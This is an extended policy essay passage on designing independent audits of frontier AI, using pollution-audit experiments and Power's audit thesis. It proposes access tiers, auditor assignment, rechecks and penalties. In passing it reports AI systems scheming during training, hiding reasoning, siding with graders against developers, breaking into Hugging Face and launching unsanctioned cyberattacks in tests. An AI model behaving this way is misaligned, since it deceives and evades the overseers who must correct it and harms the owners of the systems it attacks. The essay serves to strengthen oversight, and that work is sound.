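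The American estimate of 20% is somewhat suspect because it is about twice the effect of a government inspection. Matching can't account for everything that changes when a company decides to seek a certificate. A new manager who cares about safety might buy better equipment and apply for the certificate in the same year. Still, the evidence doesn't support dismissing management certificates as worthless, whereas Power's thesis, read strictly, would probably have predicted no effect.

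### What the experiments mean for Power

Gujarat's old audit system was an unusually pure example of the ritual Power describes. An audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, the regulator ignored the reports, and the plants could still say they had complied with the law.

But the same audit firms behaved very differently once the plants could no longer choose them and somebody checked their work. Whether an audit is a ritual therefore depends partly on incentives, which a regulator can change. Power put more weight on the demand for comfort, which is harder to change. The reformed audits also led the worst polluters to clean up, which counts against his thesis. However, the researchers measured only the pollutants that the auditors measured, so they would have missed any shift to other pollutants.

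The back-checks are also a practical answer to the question of who checks the auditor. Engineers from colleges repeated one reading in five, as part of a package that removed most of the false reports. These engineers could still have been dishonest, but they had less reason to be because their colleges never competed for the plants' business.

Honest reports were not enough by themselves. They changed what a plant did only where the board was likely to punish it.

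### What carries over to AI

The incentives carry over most easily to AI auditing. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study that compares audit systems across industries, argues that an audit may differ little from a self-assessment if the audited company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards. A lenient AI auditor may be even less likely to be found out than a lenient pollution auditor, because there may never be a disaster that exposes her report.

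Measurement is harder to carry over to AI audits. A back-check works because a second engineer can go to the same pipe with the same equipment and should get a similar number. Some AI audits can be checked the same way. A second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from the same records, and Bouchaud's count of the ads missing from X's archive was in effect a back-check of X's auditor. But evaluators have no agreed way to measure whether a frontier model would deceive its developer. Two honest evaluators could write different tests and get different answers, so a disagreement wouldn't show that either had lied. Paying them for accuracy would then reward them for agreeing with each other, which they could do most easily by running the same familiar test.

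Catastrophes are also too rare for a regulator to judge audits by counting them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of six developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that good audits would halve it. With useless audits, the chance that all six get through ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99^60, or about 55%. With good audits, it is 0.995^60, or about 74%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore give the regulator very little evidence about whether the audits worked. The California researchers could detect a 9% change in injuries because workplace injuries happen often.

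Researchers could instead count smaller incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a system during a test, which happen often enough to compare. But nobody knows how closely these incidents track the risk of a catastrophe. They may be as poor a guide as ordinary injuries on an oil platform are to the risk of a major accident there.

The small number of frontier developers is another limit. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas the results of randomly assigning a few capable evaluators to six developers would depend heavily on chance. An evaluator may also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where auditors need time to learn about a client, a regulator should assign them for longer than a year. In the supply-chain audits, however, teams with a returning auditor reported fewer violations, which is a reason not to make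 such assignments too long.

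## Designing an AI audit that finds danger and leads to action

Pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest once plants could no longer choose them, their fee covered the cost of taking measurements, and someone rechecked their work. An AI audit can copy much of that. But unlike a pollution auditor, who can walk up to the chimney, an AI auditor sees only as much of the model as the developer allows, so a good design has to start with access to the model.

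### Letting the auditor look inside

With black-box access, the auditor sends the model questions and reads the answers, as any customer could. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit, because the answers are evidence about the system itself and it carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit always requires deeper access.

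An auditor who asks a model for help making a toxin 500 times and gets 500 refusals still can't tell whether the model is capable of helping. If it is, a thief who copied the model could run it without any filters and might be able to train away the refusals. To find out what the model can do, the auditor has to switch off the filters, retrain a copy of the model or examine its internal workings. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to do these things when the stakes justify it.

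*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but can't show that it has no more than that. Even if an auditor with deep access fails to get a working cyberattack out of a model, the model might still produce one in response to better prompts.

The main drawback of giving evaluators access is that both sides risk exposing confidential information. The developer fears that its model will leak, while an evaluator who tests through the developer's own service reveals her questions to the developer, which could then train on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that a workable arrangement has to protect both sides.

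The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage leads, tried such an arrangement with Google in the summer of 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the two ran one of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even its owner isn't supposed to be able to read. AVERI's questions and Google's model went in encrypted, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost. Legal agreements and code review took most of the effort.

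The pilot had gaps. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, Google's own services verified the enclave, and the model fitted on a single chip, unlike the largest models. The pilot still tested the model by question and answer, so it made access safer but not much deeper, and nobody published a score for the model.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants outsiders to examine the training as well. It worries that a model might start to scheme partway through training and learn to hide this before anyone tests the finished version. According to MINT Research, Apollo proposes three tiers of access: to versions of the model saved during training, to the training data and the model's attempts at its training tasks, and to the developer's decisions during training. The decisions matter because a developer who sees alarming reasoning may add some nicer examples and continue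 training. Enough of these repairs, even if each is defensible, could teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning, much as Google's accidental penalty did.

Apollo has some evidence that behaviour changes a lot during training. In one test scenario, a version from late in an OpenAI training run sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, up from 40% for an earlier version. That run included no safety training, so a finished product might behave differently. Apollo also hopes to do this kind of assessment itself, but the gap it describes does exist. When outside investigators studied how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI left out how the behaviour arose in training.

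### Four levels of assurance

Auditors' access varies so much that a reader learns very little from the word "audited." Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an auditor checked and how much she took on trust. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What she could find | What she could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
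| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model through an interface, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Anything the company hides; abilities that take skill to bring out |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals; logs, decision records and interviews | Sloppy practice; results picked to look good | Problems in systems she didn't sample; long-running concealment |
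| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Checks on the hardware; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Even small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

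They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they judged that the two higher levels were not yet feasible.

The levels are meant to limit "abstraction errors", in which an audit accurately describes what it examined but gives a misleading picture of the company. For example, an auditor might test the public model thoroughly while the company's engineers use a stronger one with wider permissions. Or the company might loosen a filter the week after the auditor leaves.

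The obvious danger is that a developer could advertise "AAL-1" on its website when few customers would know that an auditor at that level takes the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields wouldn't call such an engagement an audit. Several of them also work for organisations that could do the audits, including AVERI, METR and Apollo, so they have an interest in demand for them. To their credit, they propose strict rules for auditors, such as a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company they audit.

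### Criteria the developer can't move

In most existing schemes, the audited company writes a large part of the criteria. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and pass marks. They also want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which Congress set up after Enron to do the same for auditors of American public companies. The new body would set standards with final government approval, inspect audits and take away the credentials of bad auditors. People from outside both the AI and auditing industries would have significant representation on its board, to make it harder to capture.

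Such a body would take years to build, and it would have to decide how rigid to make its criteria. Rigid criteria go out of date within months and turn into a checklist, but flexible ones let a developer shop for an auditor with a convenient view. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals fixed and let the methods change. That seems right, but somebody must still decide how much danger is acceptable, and auditors have no special authority on that question. Some proposals they cite would at least give the decision to people whom voters can remove, by having governments set the tolerable level of risk and leaving private bodies to work out how to meet it.

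A criterion also has to specify how much testing is enough. Suppose the limit is an unsanctioned cyberattack in fewer than one run in 1,000. At a true rate of exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no attack in *n* runs would be 0.999^*n*, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 runs. So the auditor needs roughly 3,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the model is within the limit. The UK AI Security Institute's July test had 43 runs for Mythos 5, which was enough to catch a model that misbehaved in nine of them. But a model that attacked in 7% of runs would have had about a 4% chance of completing 43 runs without an attack.

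A company can still move its own thresholds as its models approach them, even if the audit uses outside criteria. An easy remedy is to make the auditor report the result against both last year's threshold and this year's.

### Paying without choosing

When asked who had paid for the Google pilot, Brundage said AVERI had taken no compensation. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts free use of their models. MINT Research reports that, for auditing on a larger scale, he raised the idea of a fund that the industry pays into, under a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

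Cost would not be a serious obstacle. One AAL-2 audit a year for each of six developers would cost about $6 million in total, and rechecking a fifth of the work might add $1.2 million. The combined $7.2 million comes to about $1.2 million per developer, which is less than 0.25% of revenue for the smallest company that the Illinois law covers.

Auditors are scarce, which makes it hard to assign them by lottery. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on frontier safety evaluation at specialised non-profits and government institutes. A lottery among four organisations would add little randomness, and it could send biologists to investigate a cyberattack. It would help to draw only the lead auditor by lot and let her hire specialists. The developers would also have a strong motive to influence whoever runs the fund.

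Insurers could pay for audits instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But that works best for ordinary losses that an insurer can price, and Brundage and colleagues think insurance is less suited to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They don't recommend any payment model yet because there is little evidence on the alternatives, and Gujarat is one of the few places that have tested one.

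Back-checks need some adapting, because two honest evaluators can test the same model and disagree. The second team should therefore check the first auditor's work, not her opinion. They can establish whether she did the runs she reported, whether the transcripts support her count, and whether she left out bad runs.

The fund could also test auditors by training a copy of a model to misbehave in some specific way and giving it to them without telling them about the fault. If they found six of ten planted faults, everyone would have a rough idea of how much they miss. They would probably miss a larger share of unintended faults, since planted ones may be easier to find.

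### When a false report pays

An auditor who cares only about money will write a lenient report if she gains more from it than she expects to lose. If the gain is *G*, the penalty for a false report is *F*, and the chance of being caught is *p*, she can expect to lose money by being lenient when *p* × *F* is greater than *G*.

Suppose an honest report would cost the auditor a $2 million contract, and the penalty for a false one is $8 million. Then *p* must be more than 2 ÷ 8, so somebody must catch more than one false report in four. The other rows change one number at a time.

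| Situation | Gain from leniency | Penalty | Detection needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer chooses the auditor | $2 million | $8 million | More than 25% |
| A fund assigns the auditor, who only hopes for a job with the developer later | $200,000 | $8 million | More than 2.5% |
| The developer chooses a small auditor that can pay only $3 million before it goes bankrupt | $2 million | $3 million | More than 67% |

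Assigning the auditor cuts the necessary detection rate here by a factor of ten, more than any plausible increase in the penalty would. It also works on an auditor too small to pay a large fine.

Rechecking a random fifth of the results would probably catch an auditor who falsifies many of them. If she falsifies ten, and rechecking a falsified result always exposes it, the chance of catching her is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. But if she falsifies only the one result that decides whether the model passes, the chance is 20%, which is too low to deter her in the case shown in the first row of the table. The second team should always recheck the decisive results and sample the rest.

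Without rechecks, a false report may be discovered only after a disaster. If the hidden danger has a 1% chance of causing one in any year, and investigators would trace it back to the audit half the time, the chance of detection is 0.5% a year. The penalty would then have to exceed $400 million to deter a false report. Over ten years the chance of detection rises to nearly 5%, but the penalty would still have to be about $42 million. Few evaluators could pay that, so the threat of a lawsuit after a catastrophe is a poor way to keep auditors from filing false reports.

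### Penalties against candour

The $8 million penalty also puts an honest auditor at risk. If there is a 5% chance that the second team will wrongly conclude that she lied, her expected loss is $400,000, a fifth of the contract. She might ask for a higher fee or write a report so vague that nobody could call it false. She might also refuse to audit the most dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues expect some auditors to do this if their liability is out of proportion to their fees.

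Penalties for failing to report can also do damage. Power gave the example of Britain's new money-laundering rules in 2004, which the press expected to make accountants and lawyers file many reports just to protect themselves. An AI auditor facing such penalties would report every oddity, and the developer's staff would have to find the serious one among hundreds.

Power proposed "safe havens" for honest professional judgement. Outright rogues would still face punishment, but a reasonable opinion that later proved wrong would not count as misconduct. He also wanted people to be able to admit mistakes within their organisations without blame. He doubted that reforming liability law would achieve much by itself, because defensive habits had become part of how firms work and no firm would gain by giving them up first.

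An audit regime can keep both the penalty and the safe haven by applying the penalty to the facts in a report and the safe haven to the opinion. An auditor who claims 3,000 runs but did only 300 has lied and should lose her licence. If she did all 3,000, published the results and explained why she thought the risk was low, she should keep it even if a disaster follows. A biased auditor can still put all her leniency into the opinion, but assigning auditors removes much of her motive, and publishing the facts lets others dispute her interpretation, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey.

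Getting the developer's staff to speak candidly is harder. In Illinois, the attorney general could use an audit report to bring a case, so an engineer who knows that a safeguard is failing has some reason to keep quiet. Air accident investigators in many countries deal with this by establishing what happened and leaving blame to the courts. An AI audit could similarly keep what people say in interviews out of court, while leaving documents and test results available as evidence. But somebody harmed by the model might then not be able to use the most revealing testimony, and a company might try to put its worst facts into the protected interviews.

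Brundage and colleagues would add protected channels for whistleblowers and, at the highest level of assurance, rewards for staff who reveal hidden computing or theft. They also want a legal safe harbour for auditors and researchers who test in good faith, so that a developer can't sue them or close their accounts over a finding. The safe harbour would depend on responsible disclosure, and they warn against making it so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

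### Power's other remedies

In 1994 Power wrote in The Independent that audits, "often very demanding ones", are needed because fraud and waste would otherwise spread. But he complained that Britain had let a narrow kind of audit displace accountability that was more public, local and face to face.

For an AI audit, this would mean involving the people who could get hurt. Hospital patients could say which mistakes by a referral system they fear most, and volunteers who maintain open-source software could suggest how a rogue agent might try to fool them. Consulting them would be slow, and people outside the field may worry about the wrong things. By 2004, however, Power was describing public participation as part of an older politics of risk and calling for restoring trust in experts. The two approaches are compatible if affected people help choose the questions and experts answer them.

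Power's complaint about standardised, defensive wording also implies a different kind of report, in which an auditor explains in ordinary prose what worried her, what she tried and what changed her mind. Such a report is harder to compare with others than a table of ratings, but it can include suspicions she couldn't confirm, which would be left out of a table.

Power's most original suggestion was that a control system should be able to "observe and challenge" its own effects. For an audit, somebody would have to ask each year what the developer now does differently because of the audit, including anything it does worse. Google did a similar check when it compared two training runs and exposed the effect of its accidental penalty. An auditor is unlikely to volunteer for this, since she might find that her work changed nothing, so the fund or the oversight body would have to commission it.

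### A duty to answer

An audit achieves little if the developer can ignore the result. The Belfer Center study recommends a formal response and follow-up, which could start with a deadline of, say, 30 days for the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or refuse in writing with reasons. The auditor would then test any repair and return some months later.

The workload seems manageable, since the study counted 179 significant-risk findings in about three and a half years, or roughly 50 a year across the industry. A binding duty would probably raise that number because evaluators would have a stronger reason to report what they find.

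Developers have good reason to keep some safeguards secret, so in its public answer a developer could state only that it made a repair and that the auditor confirmed it. The auditor would still see the details. A more serious problem is that a deadline encourages quick repairs. A developer might train the model on the exact prompts it failed and pass the retest without fixing the underlying fault, so the auditor needs fresh prompts for every retest. If the auditor and the developer disagree about whether a finding is real, an arbitrator could decide, as Brundage and colleagues propose for disputes that can't be resolved within the audit.

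### Reports that admit their limits

Brundage and colleagues want each report to state which risks the auditor examined, which she left out and why, the level of assurance, and her conclusions and reasons. The public might get only a summary, but the auditor would have to confirm that it was fair. If the developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count that against it, as financial auditing standards already allow.

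They also want audit conclusions to expire. A certificate would name the model version and safeguards it covers, and would stop being valid when these changed materially. This would prevent a company from advertising a certificate that predates its current models. Deciding what counts as material is difficult because developers change their systems constantly and nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review.

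An auditor's honest statement of what an audit did not cover can look a lot like the defensive disclaimers that Power disliked. A disclaimer such as "Our procedures did not cover clinical outcomes" protects the auditor. A stated limit is useful if it would change what a reader does next. For example, a reader who learns that the developer refused to let the auditors test the version its own engineers use can see where the danger might be.

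### What the published designs would catch

The designs cover different faults, and each has a gap that another could fill.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes the industry's approach, in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and outsiders may confirm either stage or add expertise the company lacks. The Center for Democracy and Technology is more concerned with scope, and warns that a scheme can overlook the most important causes of harm or the harms that affect people most. Its example is New York's hiring law, which seems too narrow to have changed much. The table also includes AIUC's quarterly tests of AI agents.

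| Design | Would catch | Would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assurance levels (Brundage and colleagues) | A shallow audit presented as a deep one | A finding that the developer ignores |
| Duty to respond (Belfer Center) | A known danger that nobody fixed | A danger that no evaluator found |
| Attention to scope (Center for Democracy and Technology) | A scheme aimed at the wrong harm | By itself, a lenient auditor in a well-aimed scheme |
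| Quarterly retesting (AIUC) | A product that has become less safe since the last test | A fault outside the tests, or one that causes harm between them |
| Training-run assessments (Apollo) | Scheming that disappears before the final version | Harm from how customers use a well-trained model |
| Outside confirmation (Frontier Model Forum) | Mistakes in tests that the developer chose to share | Whatever it didn't share |

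Even with quarterly retesting, a fault that appears at a random time will exist for about six weeks on average before the next test, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. This is a reason to monitor the fastest-changing parts of a system automatically, as Brundage and colleagues also propose.

### A specification for one audit

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can work alone for several days, and the question is whether it will attack computer systems that nobody asked it to touch. An audit that borrows from these designs might work as follows. The numbers are only suggestions.

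1. An outside body sets the limit before testing begins: an unsanctioned attack in fewer than one run in 1,000. The auditor needs about 3,000 clean runs to pass the model, and the developer supplies the computing power.
2. An industry fund picks the lead auditor by lot, pays her $1.5 million and appoints her for two years. The developer can object only to a conflict of interest.
3. She gets the release version and two versions from earlier in training, with filters on and off, along with the model's full written reasoning, incident records and interviews with staff. She counts an unexplained refusal of access against the developer.
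4. The developer never sees her prompts. Maintainers of open-source projects help her to choose the scenarios. She also samples records of real use, in case the model recognises her tests, and she judges the model by its actions and not by its explanations.
5. A second team rechecks every decisive result and a random fifth of the others. Inventing or hiding a result costs the auditor her licence and an $8 million penalty. A reasoned opinion that turns out to be wrong costs her nothing.
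6. Nobody may use staff interviews as evidence in court. Documents and test results have no such protection.
7. The developer answers each adverse finding within 30 days. It doesn't release the model until the auditor has confirmed the repair with new prompts, and she tests again after six months.
8. She publishes the report without needing the developer's permission. It states what she tested, what she couldn't test, how sure she is and what kind of information the developer removed. The conclusion expires after six months, or sooner if the developer materially changes the model or its safeguards.

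The seventh item would meet the most resistance, because a delay of a few months could cost a developer far more than the audit. Illinois law doesn't require the item, but a developer could write it into its own safety framework. Once the Illinois duties begin in 2028, the state could fine the developer for breaking that promise.
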